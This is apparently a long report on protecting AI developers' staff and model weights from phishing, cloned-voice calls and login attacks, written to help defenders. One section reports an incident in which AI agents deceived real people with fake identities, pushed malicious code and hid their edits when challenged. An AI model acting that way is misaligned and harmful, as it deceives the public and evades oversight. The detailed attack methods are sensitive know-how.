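Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that employers should stop running surprise phishing tests on their staff. It compares these tests to early fire drills, which organisers sometimes held without warning, as if the fire were real. Those drills were more likely to injure people than to help them survive a fire. Survival rates began to rise when buildings got wider doors, lit exit signs and later sprinklers, and announced drills replaced surprise ones.

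In Google's proposed drill, staff receive an email labelled as a phishing exercise, with instructions for reporting it. They complete the drill by reporting the email. The employer records how many people do so, how long the first report takes, and how many reports have arrived after one, four, eight and 24 hours. Google suggests that employers give auditors these figures instead of the number of people who clicked.

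Google also argues that surprise tests make staff feel tricked and flood the security team with needless reports. Its objection to bypassing mail filters is stronger. Google has to run annual tests under FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, whose guidance requires companies to bypass their technical defences during the test. The bypass artificially raises the click rate, and an attacker may be able to exploit it if someone forgets to remove it.

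Google is less convincing when it cites the logistics company experiment by Lain and colleagues as evidence that phishing tests are counterproductive. Both halves of the experiment received the tests, so it is evidence against the training page, not the tests. The complaint about needless reports is also odd, since a drill asks every employee to send one, though the security team would know when to expect them.

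The best argument for surprise tests is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, so only an unannounced message shows what they do on a busy morning. Phishing also differs from a fire in that noticing the deception is often the hardest part of dealing with it. An announced drill shows whether employees can find the reporting button, but not whether they would recognize a phish they should report.

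Surprise tests may also serve as reminders, which *Content, Nudges and Incentives* suggests are more useful than lessons. Over half of the 21 employees whom Schöps and colleagues interviewed asked for more frequent tests.

Google replies that practice will never make people catch every phish, so a company should rely on passkeys and on requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. Google says such defences largely ended its own worries about stolen passwords nearly a decade ago. It can therefore give up surprise tests more easily than a hospital whose staff still type passwords.

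NCSC's view is closer to Google's. It thinks employers overemphasise simulations and that people who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes. If a company does run simulations, NCSC wants it to count reports as well as clicks. But the agency still supports teaching people to recognise phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agency Wants Fresh Approach to Combat Phishing* quotes one of its staff as saying that "it's still worth training users to spot suspicious links", partly because attackers also target personal accounts.

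NCSC also mentions companies that ask staff to write their own phishing emails in a friendly competition, which teaches them how the persuasion works. An AI developer that tries this should delete the entries afterwards, since an attacker could use them against its staff.

Google gives no results from its drills, and none of the experiments described so far compared drills with surprise tests. A large employer could assign staff at random to one or the other, then send both groups an unannounced phishing message and see which group reported it sooner.

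Until someone does this, a company like Frances's can reasonably use both the annual drill and the quarterly surprise messages. The drill shows who can report a message and how quickly the security team responds. The surprise messages give people practice and remind them of the threat, and the company doesn't need to record who clicks. If staff come to resent the surprise messages, the company can drop them without losing much information, since its click rate wouldn't show whether the training worked.

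## Preparing small teams for attacks written for them

In a large workforce, every click on a phishing message makes work for the security team, so a lower click rate reduces that work even if it never reaches zero. But when a small team can copy the model weights, an attacker needs to fool only one member, so the useful figure is the chance that at least one of them fails.

Suppose Frances Tull is one of ten people with access to the weights, and an attacker writes to all ten. If each person independently has a probability p of falling for the message, the chance that at least one of n people does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten people and p = 10%, the team's risk is 65%. Training as effective as the hospital's would lower p to 8.3% and the team's risk to 58%. A message that fooled 30% of its readers would raise the team's risk to 97%. To reduce that risk to 10%, the team would have to lower p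 to about 1%.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one person reports the message. If each of the ten reports 5.6% of the time, as staff did at the university Hydari and colleagues studied, that chance is 44%. If each reports 20% of the time, it is 89%. A team therefore gains a lot from better reporting, although the follow-up email in the Florida trial raised the reporting rate only from 7% to 10%.

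These figures assume that the ten people respond independently, which is only roughly true because a lure may suit a whole team or nobody on it. If half of an attacker's lures fooled 20% of readers and the other half fooled no one, the average would still be 10%, but the chance of at least one failure would be 45% instead of 65%. Differences between people raise that chance. A team with one member who falls for 55% of lures and nine who fall for 5% also averages 10%, but its chance of at least one failure is 72%. Reporting varies even more from person to person. At the university's rates, the chance that someone on a team of ten reports the next message is 34% if nobody reported the last one and 61% if one member did.

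When an attacker sends a message to only one employee, nobody else can report it, and she has no reason to report it if it convinces her. But if she sees through it, her report can protect the rest of her team, since the attacker may well try one of them next. Suppose an attacker approaches the ten members of a team in turn, each has a 10% chance of being fooled, and the first report from someone who wasn't fooled puts everyone else fully on guard. The attacker's overall chance of fooling someone is 65% if nobody reports, 52% if people report 5.6% of the approaches, and 32% if they report 20%.

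Staff can report unusual approaches more easily if the team keeps a shared list of them, including the polite ones. Someone invited to record a podcast is less likely to be flattered, and more likely to be suspicious, if the list shows that two colleagues received similar invitations last month.

### Emails that an AI model researches and writes

Spear phishing used to take a skilled person's time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that a person took about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand. The researchers' AI tool did the same work for about four cents.

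The researchers tested the tool on 101 volunteers recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know they would be phishing emails. The tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed a message without human help. About 54% of recipients clicked, compared with 12% of those who got a control message adapted from ordinary spam. A message written by human experts also had a 54% click rate.

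Each group had only about 25 people, so 12% means three clicks, and the true rate for the AI messages could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The experts wrote a single message offering research work to students in any field, and it did as well as the individually tailored ones. A story that suits the reader's situation may matter more than personal facts.

A much larger field experiment has since found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing messages to 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system started from an email address, read up to five web pages about the person and wrote a message, all for about three cents. About 10% of the 3,310 people sent these messages clicked, compared with about 4% for generic messages. A senior researcher who spent seven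 minutes on each of 100 people got 24% of them to click.

Among people with some public information online, messages tailored by AI got a little less than twice the click rate of generic ones. The researchers sent generic messages to about 600 such people, and around 6% clicked. The paper describes the AI messages as almost tripling the click rate, but this overstates the effect of tailoring, because it compares people who all had public information online with a group in which most had none.

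Still, a developer should plan for a click rate higher than 10%. The university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise a week earlier, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. An attacker who wants model weights can use a better model and take more than seven minutes. At the 24% click rate for hand-written messages, the chance that at least one of ten people clicks is 94%.

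People with the most information online clicked on about 6% of the tailored messages, half the rate of those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that when their system had a lot of material, it paraphrased and drifted off topic, which made the messages less specific. Better models may not have this weakness.

Attackers need very little material to write a tailored message. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generated emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people but never sent them. Ten to 15 posts per person provided most of the useful information, and a typical email used only one or two true details from them. Deleting some old posts is therefore unlikely to protect anyone.

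*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which details help an attacker. Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers for their employer, job, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, then had an AI model write messages using more or less of this information. With each of three added layers of detail, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the least detailed messages to the most. Among people who said they would not click, more detail meant fewer reports and more deletions, which is a problem for a team that relies on reporting. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

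Messages from a named person who mentioned a real coworker did best, although the researchers made this comparison only after collecting the data. Everyone in the survey knew that the messages were phishing, so their answers are a poor guide to how often they would click at work. Even so, the finding suggests that staff could make a habit of checking with a coworker when a stranger claims that the coworker recommended them.

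Filters offer limited help. The German university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 messages. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues asked an AI model whether emails looked suspicious, and it flagged 97% of 363 phishing messages and none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen is too few to show how often such a model would flag genuine emails. An opening email with no link or attachment, like TA419's invitations, also contains little for the model to detect.

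### Phone calls and cloned voices

A caller can answer objections, which an email can't. The security firm Mandiant, quoted by the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026), warns that automated defences are much less effective against a live conversation. In 2025, callers persuaded employees at dozens of organisations to grant them access. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) adds that attackers now use voice clones, AI-generated copies of a particular person's voice, but gives no figures.

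People can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Short listening lessons don't seem to fix this. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, they changed listeners' brain activity but did not make their answers more accurate.

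Suspicious listeners also mistake human callers for AI. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call, in most cases a scam. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants correctly identified human callers less than half the time. Those who often used AI were no better at spotting it. A team should learn not to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity when the caller wants access, rather than spend its time learning to detect fake voices.

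Overall, 16.5% of people who judged a scam said they would or might comply, and 36% did when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The real rates could be much lower, because people were only saying what they might do and the figures include everyone who was unsure. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded.

The researchers worry most about cost, because they estimate that paying Americans to make scam calls loses money, while using some AI voices already makes a small profit. The lower cost matters more to the general public than to Frances, because a spy who wants model weights could always afford to pay someone to phone her.

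*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a test of a briefing. In the experiment, 240 people each played an employee of an invented company who held both sensitive and harmless information, and an AI phone caller tried to get the sensitive information. Before the call, participants received one of four levels of warning. Of those who got no warning about disclosing information, 77% gave the sensitive information away, compared with 33% of those who got the strongest warning.

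That is a far larger benefit than any lesson produced in the email experiments. Some of it probably comes from the set-up, since the secrets were fictional, the participants didn't risk annoying a real boss, and the call came while the warning was fresh. The result is encouraging for briefings, but a team can't rely on them alone. If the caller tried ten people who each had a 33% chance of giving in, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would reveal the secret.

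### The AI agent that contacted real people

In these experiments, the researchers set out to deceive people. In July 2026, however, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) tried to deceive strangers without being told to. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes what happened.

AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To see the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

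In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run them.

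The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thinks that several attempts came close to working and that only human vigilance stopped them.

The incident is weak evidence of how often this will happen, because the test conditions were unusual and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately. AISI also can't tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. But the incident does show that one agent can play several people at once, as the XZ Utils attackers probably did. Small teams should stop treating agreement among several strangers as a sign that any of them is genuine.

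### What to prepare, and on what evidence

A small team's one advantage over a workforce is that the company can spend time on each member. The plan below takes a little over three hours per person in the first year, or about 65 hours for the 20 priority staff at Frances's company. Most of the plan rests on practitioners' judgement, and the times are also matters of judgement.

| Preparation | Time for each person | Evidence |
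|---|---|---|
| Individual briefing, including a warning about phone calls | 45 minutes a year | Partly tested: the warning worked in Figueiredo and colleagues' role-play, but the study did not test a personal briefing |
| Help with personal accounts, and advice for relatives | 1 hour, once | Judgement |
| Second-channel checks | A few minutes whenever a request calls for one | Judgement, with indirect support from the studies of cloned voices |
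| Rehearsed calls and recruiter approaches | 30 minutes, twice a year | Judgement |
| Permission to refuse or delay an executive | No extra time | Judgement |
| Red-team exercise with consent | 30 minutes a year, mostly for the debrief | Judgement: exercises expose weak procedures, but may not make people harder to fool |

### Briefings, personal accounts and families

Whoever searched for staff while drawing up the priority list already has most of the material for the briefings. For Frances, this might include her latest paper, a co-author's name, a conference she will attend next month and her sister's public Instagram account.

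The briefer shows Frances what a stranger can find out about her and asks which messages she would be pleased to receive. She might mention a question about her paper, an invitation to speak, or a job offer. For each, they work out what the sender would eventually have to ask her to do. Someone posing as a co-author would ask her to sign in to see a "shared draft", and someone posing as a conference organiser might ask her to install something before a call. Frances leaves with a short list of likely approaches and the point at which each becomes dangerous.

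She may want to take down her home address or personal phone number, but she doesn't need to hide her career. The company should then delete the profile, which would be very useful to an attacker, and should not send a copy to her manager. Czybik and colleagues kept the profiles in their study on secured local servers and deleted them afterward.

SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI's staff at their personal addresses, so the company should also offer help with private accounts. It can pay for security keys, help set them up and let staff report suspicious messages sent to those accounts. Accepting help has to be voluntary, and the security team should never ask to read or monitor a private account, or staff will reasonably decline the help.

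Employees' relatives need only a few minutes of advice. If someone they know phones in distress and asks for money or information, they should hang up and call that person on the number they already have. They should also know that a friendly stranger may ask where the employee is travelling or what the employee is working on. The company can give relatives a number to call if something seems odd, with no obligation to use it.

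### Making second-channel checks a habit

A second-channel check works only if the attacker does not control the second channel. Replying to the email being checked or calling a number in its signature does not count. Caller ID doesn't help either, because callers can fake it. If an attacker has taken over a colleague's work account, a chat message to that account may also reach the attacker, so a phone call or a conversation in person is safer.

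The team should settle the details before anyone needs them:

- Each member gives the others a phone number in person, and everyone saves it.
- The team checks every request at which all staff learn to pause, such as one to sign in or install something, and also any request to share restricted files.
- The person who receives the request makes the call. If the requester rings first, the recipient hangs up and calls back.
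- For an outsider, the recipient finds the organisation's main number independently and asks for the person by name.
- If nobody answers, the request waits or goes to a named deputy.

A secret phrase is quicker, and some teams might prefer one, but it may suit a family better than a company. People forget phrases, and an attacker who reads one in an email or hears it on a call can reuse it.

People will skip calling back to verify a request if they do it only in emergencies, because it feels like an accusation. The team can make these calls routine by using them for small requests too, with senior staff going first. For example, when the technical chief asks Frances to add someone to a shared folder, she calls back to confirm, which takes 40 seconds. After a few months, the security lead can ask each person when they last made one of these calls. Anyone who can't remember probably needs more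 practice.

### Rehearsing calls and refusing executives

In a rehearsal, everyone knows that the call is practice. A colleague phones the help desk posing as the technical chief, stranded at an airport and locked out of an account. The help-desk worker has to say they will call back on the number on file, hang up, and make that call. The colleague then makes this harder by getting angry, explaining why the number on file won't work, and claiming that someone has approved the request. They repeat the exercise until hanging up feels normal. The help desk should rehearse first because its staff can reset other people's logins.

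A recruiter's approach is slower and more pleasant. The recruiter first praises Frances's work, then asks about her team, her current project and finally the design of an unreleased model. She practises saying what she can discuss and stopping there. The company must also make clear that talking to recruiters is not disloyal, or she won't add the approach to the shared list.

The company's own recruiters can practice handling the reverse case, in which a candidate answers well and has a polished profile but always has a reason why a former employer can't confirm anything.

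These rehearsals achieve little if staff expect trouble for refusing a real executive. The business school IMD argues that faked executives succeed partly because organisations train people to respond quickly to senior authority. It suggests staff should know how their leaders normally communicate, so an odd request stands out. This helps, but a good impostor will copy the leader's manner. Falkenstein (2025), who leads attack exercises at the security firm IOActive, recommends controls that give a team time to slow down and verify requests even when the impersonation is perfect.

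The chief executive should state in writing that anyone may put them on hold, hang up on them or refuse their urgent requests until a check confirms their identity, and that nobody will be punished for being rude to them by mistake. Staff will believe this promise once a help-desk worker hangs up on the real chief executive and is thanked for it.

### Red-team exercises with consent

In a red-team exercise, an employer hires people to attack it as a real adversary would. *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* describes one that Mandiant ran. The testers cloned a manager's voice from public recordings and phoned someone who probably worked for that manager, giving a real network outage as the reason for the call. The employee trusted the voice, clicked past two security warnings and downloaded the testers' program. This suggests that on-screen warnings are much less effective when a trusted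 voice tells someone to ignore them, though one case can't show how often such attacks work.

Impersonating leaders can also disrupt a company. Lain and colleagues planned to include a fake message from the chief executive in their experiment at the logistics company, but it caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it. An exercise against a small team is more personal still, so it needs the participants' consent and some limits beyond those of an ordinary phishing test:

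- Participants agree to a period of several months in which an attempt may come, and can withdraw without giving a reason.
- Testers leave out relatives, private accounts, health and immigration status.
- Testers clone a voice only with its owner's permission, and delete the clone and any profiles afterwards.
- Testers never keep a participant's session, and any program they ask someone to install does nothing harmful.
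- Testers tell the participant the truth the same day.

Asking people to consent to an exercise makes them more alert. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which staff clicked more often when they had no warning, so a team that passes an exercise may still fall for a real attack. This limitation is acceptable because the exercise is meant to find weak procedures, and a team of ten is too small to measure a success rate anyway.

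The testers should record whether anyone verified the request through a second channel, how long it took the security team to hear about the attempt, and what access a real attacker would have gained. In a small team, managers can work out who did what even from a report without names, so they should get only the list of things to fix. If a tester talks a help-desk worker into resetting another employee's login, the first thing to fix is the rule that lets one person reset a login alone.

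## Login and approval procedures that hold when someone is deceived

If one help-desk worker can reset a login alone, an attacker who deceives that worker can get in however well everyone else is trained. The main alternative to training is to arrange the work so that one person's mistake is not enough for an attack to succeed. An employer can use logins that an attacker cannot relay, and can require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. RAND advises companies to enforce such policies through software, which also spares busy staff from remembering them.

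### How a security key defeats a relay attack

A six-digit code would not have protected Frances Tull from the relay attack. A code app and the real site share a secret number, and each combines it with the time to produce the same digits. For a texted code, the site generates the digits and sends them. Either way, the site can check only that the digits are correct and recent, not which page Frances typed them into. The attacker's server can therefore pass them on within a few seconds, while they still work.

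A security key works differently:

1. When Frances registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of matching numbers. The private number stays inside the key, and the site stores the public one.
2. Each time she logs in, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the page she is actually on.
4. The key looks for a private number that belongs to that address. If it has one, Frances touches the key, which uses the private number to sign the challenge.
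5. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and checks that the login came from its own address.

On the attacker's page, this process fails at the fourth step. The attacker can forward a genuine challenge from Microsoft, but the browser still gives the key the fake page's address, and the key has no private number for that address. NIST calls this name binding. Frances doesn't have to notice that the page is fake, and she can't read the private number to a caller because she never sees it.

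A passkey works the same way but is stored on a phone or computer. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync through a personal account such as Apple's iCloud Keychain. Since attackers have written to AI staff at their personal addresses, people who can copy the model weights should use the kind that stays on one device.

### The attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare

In 2022 the same attackers apparently used the same method on two technology companies with different login procedures, which created something close to a natural experiment.

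Twilio sends text messages for other companies. In mid-July 2022, its current and former employees received hundreds of texts that claimed to be from its IT department and linked to fake login pages. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) states that some employees entered their passwords, which the attackers used to get into internal tools. The intrusion affected the accounts of 209 customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's login-code app. Twilio noticed it on 4 August, about three weeks after the texts began.

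On 20 July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, received similar texts in less than a minute. Cloudflare (2022) found that three of them entered their passwords on the fake login page. The page also asked for a code, but Cloudflare doesn't use codes. Every employee has a security key, and every application requires it. The attackers tried the passwords on the real login page but could not get in without a key.

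The companies differed in how they responded to the texts as well as in their use of keys. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts within about a minute. The security team blocked the fake site on company devices two minutes later and warned all staff six minutes after that. This probably reduced the number of victims, but it came too late for the three who gave their passwords. Cloudflare recorded login attempts that used the correct password but failed because the attackers had no key, which is good evidence that the keys protected those accounts.

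Twilio's evidence is weaker because the company doesn't say what its staff used to log in besides passwords. It does cite researchers who found that the attackers' fake pages also collected one-time codes. After the attack, Twilio gave all its employees security keys and added compulsory training. Cloudflare also credits several of its own products, and those claims deserve more caution than its claim about security keys, which it buys from other companies.

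Comparisons like this are rare. Help Net Security (2026) notes that Microsoft did not disclose how many people lost their accounts in the April 2026 campaign that fooled Frances, so outsiders can't compare employers that used keys with those that did not.

Attackers can bypass a security key, so a login that requires one does not stop every phishing attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, overstated the protection when it argued that if an employee with this kind of login falls for a phishing email, "the attack will still fail" (CISA 2022).

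### Weaker logins left in place

Many accounts accept a security key but still allow a texted code, in case the owner loses the key. An attacker can then use a fake login page to ask for the code, so the key doesn't protect the account. A company therefore has to turn off texted codes as well as hand out keys.

Microsoft is moving its business customers toward phishing-resistant login. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) began making passkeys the default in its login service for businesses, and in February 2027 it will stop delivering text and voice codes itself. Employers can still buy codes through a phone company, so some will keep the weaker login. Unusual working conditions don't always justify keeping it. CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story* describes how the US Department of Agriculture, which has over 130,000 employees, adopted phishing-resistant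 login for staff who couldn't use its standard identity cards. Some were seasonal workers, and others worked in laboratories where decontamination would have destroyed the cards.

The change to passkeys also gives attackers a convincing story. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who tell employees that they need to register a new passkey. While an employee follows the instructions on a fake site and gives away a password and a code, the attacker registers their own passkey in the employee's real account. Microsoft then sends the employee an email confirming the new passkey, which the employee expects.

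Okta, the login company where Bordjiba works, saw these attempts but no account takeovers. Microsoft (2026) investigated similar calls in which intruders did get in, often adding their own phone or authenticator app so that they could return.

The company can hand out the first pair of security keys in person and let staff add a login method only from a company computer, after signing in with an existing key. It should also alert the employee and the security team whenever someone adds a login method to the employee's account.

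### Device codes

An attacker who uses a device code may not need a fake login page. Meeting-room screens and televisions have no convenient keyboard, so they display a short code that the user enters on the real login site from another device. An attacker can start this process on their own computer and send the code to an employee. If the employee enters the code on Microsoft's real login page and signs in, Microsoft gives the attacker's computer access to the employee's account.

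A security key doesn't protect against this because the page is genuine. *The New Hotness in Phishing* (Taiwo and Dubree, 2026) adds that the approval prompts are genuine too, and that the method often gets past a company's rules on who can sign in and from where.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* described attackers who created websites for nonexistent events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation, and promised free subscriptions to visitors who signed in. Visitors who chose to sign in with Microsoft got a device code and then a relay page, while those who chose Google got only a relay page. Push Security, which discovered the campaign, didn't know how the links reached people. The same month, *How attackers turned a Teams meeting booking into a device code phishing trap* (Zorz, 2026) reported that an employee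 of a construction firm had fallen for a device-code request hidden in a fake meeting booking.

Criminals can rent the tools for these attacks from more than one service, so shutting services down one at a time is not much of a defence. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes how the company helped disrupt one such service in September, but the attackers behind the fake AI events used another.

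An employer can block device codes. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) advises companies to check which of their systems need the codes and block them everywhere else. At Frances's company, the only exceptions might be a few meeting-room screens. Where an employer can't block the codes, staff need a rule never to enter a login code that someone else sent them.

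### Stolen sessions and malicious software

After Frances signs in, her session continues without the key, and a malicious program on her laptop could copy the session. One defence is to restrict mail and files to managed devices, which are computers that the company administers and can check. An attacker who copies Frances's session to another computer should then be unable to use it. This rule also adds a second barrier against relay attacks, because the attacker's server is not a managed device.

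In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker signed in from an unmanaged computer, reached the account's login settings within about three minutes and was requesting documents after 11 minutes. An employee's report would have had to arrive very quickly to prevent the document requests.

The rule doesn't help if the malicious program runs on the managed computer. An employee could install a fake update during a call, as the maintainer of axios did. The company can prevent this by allowing only approved software, but researchers often need to try new tools. People who can reach the weights may therefore need an ordinary computer for email and experiments and a separate, locked-down one for handling the weights.

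Employers can also block or isolate links and attachments from outside. Isolation means opening the page or file on a separate server and sending the employee only an image of it, so a malicious program never reaches the employee's computer. Isolation suits recruiters and user-support staff, who have to open files from strangers. It would probably have contained the attachment that SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI's staff. However, people can still type a password into an isolated page unless the company makes it read-only.

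After the 2022 attack, Cloudflare decided to restrict or isolate websites whose addresses had been registered within the past 24 hours. The attackers had registered their fake address less than 40 minutes before sending the texts, so Cloudflare's automatic detection did not block the site in time. A one-day delay causes little disruption and would have caught this site on company devices, but some of the texts went to personal phones. Attackers could also avoid the restriction by registering the address a week early.

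### Checking who is asking for a new login

If a help desk replaces lost security keys on request, an attacker can get around them by posing as an employee who has lost one. Giving each employee two keys makes these requests rarer. Neither a familiar voice nor knowledge of the company proves that a caller is who they claim to be.

Calling back on the number on file is the basic check, but criminals can sometimes take over a phone number. For the 20 priority staff at Frances's company, the help desk could also follow these rules:

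- The employee collects the new key in person and shows identification. If they are travelling, their manager confirms the request in a call that the help desk makes.
- A second help-desk worker approves the reset.
- Nobody can change the phone number on file and reset the login on the same day.
- The employee, their manager and the security team all get an alert.

If Frances loses both keys at a conference abroad, she may go a day without access to the weights. The company should decide in advance to accept that delay, or someone will make an exception for her and later for an impostor.

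Staff also need a way to confirm that they are dealing with the real help desk, as Bordjiba recommends. The simplest way is for the help desk to promise never to phone people and ask them to sign in or change a login method. Anyone who gets such a call can then hang up and report it.

### Two-person approval

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators. At Frances's company, these tasks would include copying the weights and releasing code. The Forum bases its advice on its members' practices and doesn't measure how well two-person approval works, but simple arithmetic shows that the choice of approvers matters.

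Suppose an attacker approaches all 12 people who can reach the weights, and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled. If any one of them can copy the weights alone, the attacker has a 72% chance of success. If copying the weights requires any two of the 12, the chance is 34%. If the second approval has to come from one of three people outside the group, and the attacker approaches them too, the chance is 19%.

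The real risk is probably higher than 19%, because the two mistakes aren't independent. An attacker who has taken over Frances's account can send a request in her name, and the approver has good reason to trust her. Approvers should phone the requester before approving a request. The system should also show them what will be copied and where it will go, so they don't have to rely on the requester's description. The intruder in Microsoft's investigation opened an approvals application about three minutes after signing in, so each approval should require a new touch of the approver's key.

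An approval also has to be recorded somewhere an attacker can't forge it. *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in August 2026, criminals posing as chief executives sent finance staff more than a million emails in three days. The emails contained a fake invoice, a forged email thread and the executive's supposed approval. A finance worker who accepts an approval by email relies only on their own judgement.

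A second approval would have stopped the attackers from publishing poisoned versions of the axios software library through one maintainer's account. It might not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which a reviewer could easily have missed. Approvers stop reading carefully if they see 30 requests a day, so the company should require a second approval only for a few actions that could do serious damage.

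### Suppliers

The security of a company's logins can depend on other companies' staff. Okta used Twilio as one of its two services for texting login codes, and Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the intruders at Twilio accessed data relevant to Okta. Okta then moved its texts to the other service. Training Okta's employees could not have prevented the intrusion, but customers that used security keys didn't depend on texted codes.

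Attackers can also use a supplier's genuine features to deceive staff. *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* (Jennings, 2026) describes how someone created an OpenAI organisation in Push Security's name and used OpenAI's own invitation feature to invite Push employees to join. An employee who accepted might have put confidential work into a workspace the attacker controlled. Staff should join workspaces on suppliers' services only through a link on the company's internal site.

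### What people still have to do, and what it costs

These procedures still leave people to make the decisions that software can't, such as whether to answer a stranger's question about an unreleased model, hire a candidate or approve a request. People also have to report what happened to them, because in many of the intrusions Microsoft investigated, an employee's memory of a call or text was the earliest, and sometimes the only, evidence of how the attack began.

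Training and security keys therefore protect against different things.

| Attack | An hour of training a year | A pair of security keys |
|---|---|---|
| Relay attack | Changes the click rate by a point or two, perhaps in the wrong direction | Stops it, if the account accepts no weaker login |
| Device-code request | Untested | No protection |
| Fake update or malicious attachment | Little evidence | No protection |
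| Call to the help desk for a reset | Rehearsal may help, but is untested | No protection if the help desk replaces keys on request |
| Conversation that draws out research | A warning helped in one role-play | No protection |
| Forged payment approval | Little evidence | No protection |

To compare the costs, suppose that an hour of an employee's time costs $100 and that a security key costs $50 and lasts five years. Suppose also that setting up a pair of keys takes half an hour, that staff lose one key in ten each year, and that engineers spend 100 hours connecting the keys to the company's systems.

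For 60 employees over five years, an hour of training a year costs $30,000 and the keys cost $22,000. If connecting older systems took 180 hours, the two would cost the same. Using passkeys on devices staff already have would save $9,000 of the $22,000, since Microsoft doesn't charge extra for passkeys.

Suppose each employee receives four phishing messages a year and gives up a password 2.99% of the time, the rate at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied. That comes to about seven stolen passwords a year. If training prevents 9.5% of them, the relative reduction in clicks at the hospital, each prevented theft costs about $8,800. The keys make all seven stolen passwords useless to the attacker, for about $600 each. Even if training prevented half of the thefts, each prevented theft would cost about $1,700. Changing the number of messages would change all these costs by the same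 proportion, so the keys would still be cheaper.

A company that can't afford both security keys and staff training should buy the keys. If it can afford both, it should spend most of the training time on attacks that the keys don't stop.

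## What rules and security benchmarks ask of AI developers

The evidence supports buying security keys first and training staff mainly on the attacks that keys don't stop, but no regulator requires AI developers to do this. The rules for developers focus on the models and the computers that hold them. The two documents with the most detail about staff are a European code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, and RAND's benchmarks, which are not binding.

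### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. These companies must protect their models from theft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists the protections that a company can adopt to show that it meets this requirement.

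A company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code must still prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

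The duties depend on the model, so a company with 60 employees can have them too. The Code's text in *AI Act Documents* exempts a model from the security commitments if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Frances Tull's employer would therefore have to protect a leading model but not a mediocre one.

An appendix to the Code pairs each security objective with a measure. The only measure it lists for reducing the risk of social engineering is email filtering for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts. It does not include an awareness course, simulated phishing or rehearsed calls.

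Leaving out awareness courses is defensible, since the usual training changes the click rate so little. Relying on a filter is harder to defend, because a filter can't stop a phone call, and the filter at the German university that Czybik and colleagues studied missed almost every phishing message.

The bigger gap is in the item on logins, which includes multifactor authentication but doesn't specify that it must be phishing-resistant, so a code from a phone app would do. Frances's employer had a mail filter and multifactor login, and she still lost her session. Other items in the appendix might limit the damage, including alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, intrusion-detection software on every device, and a security team to respond.

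### Training about insiders

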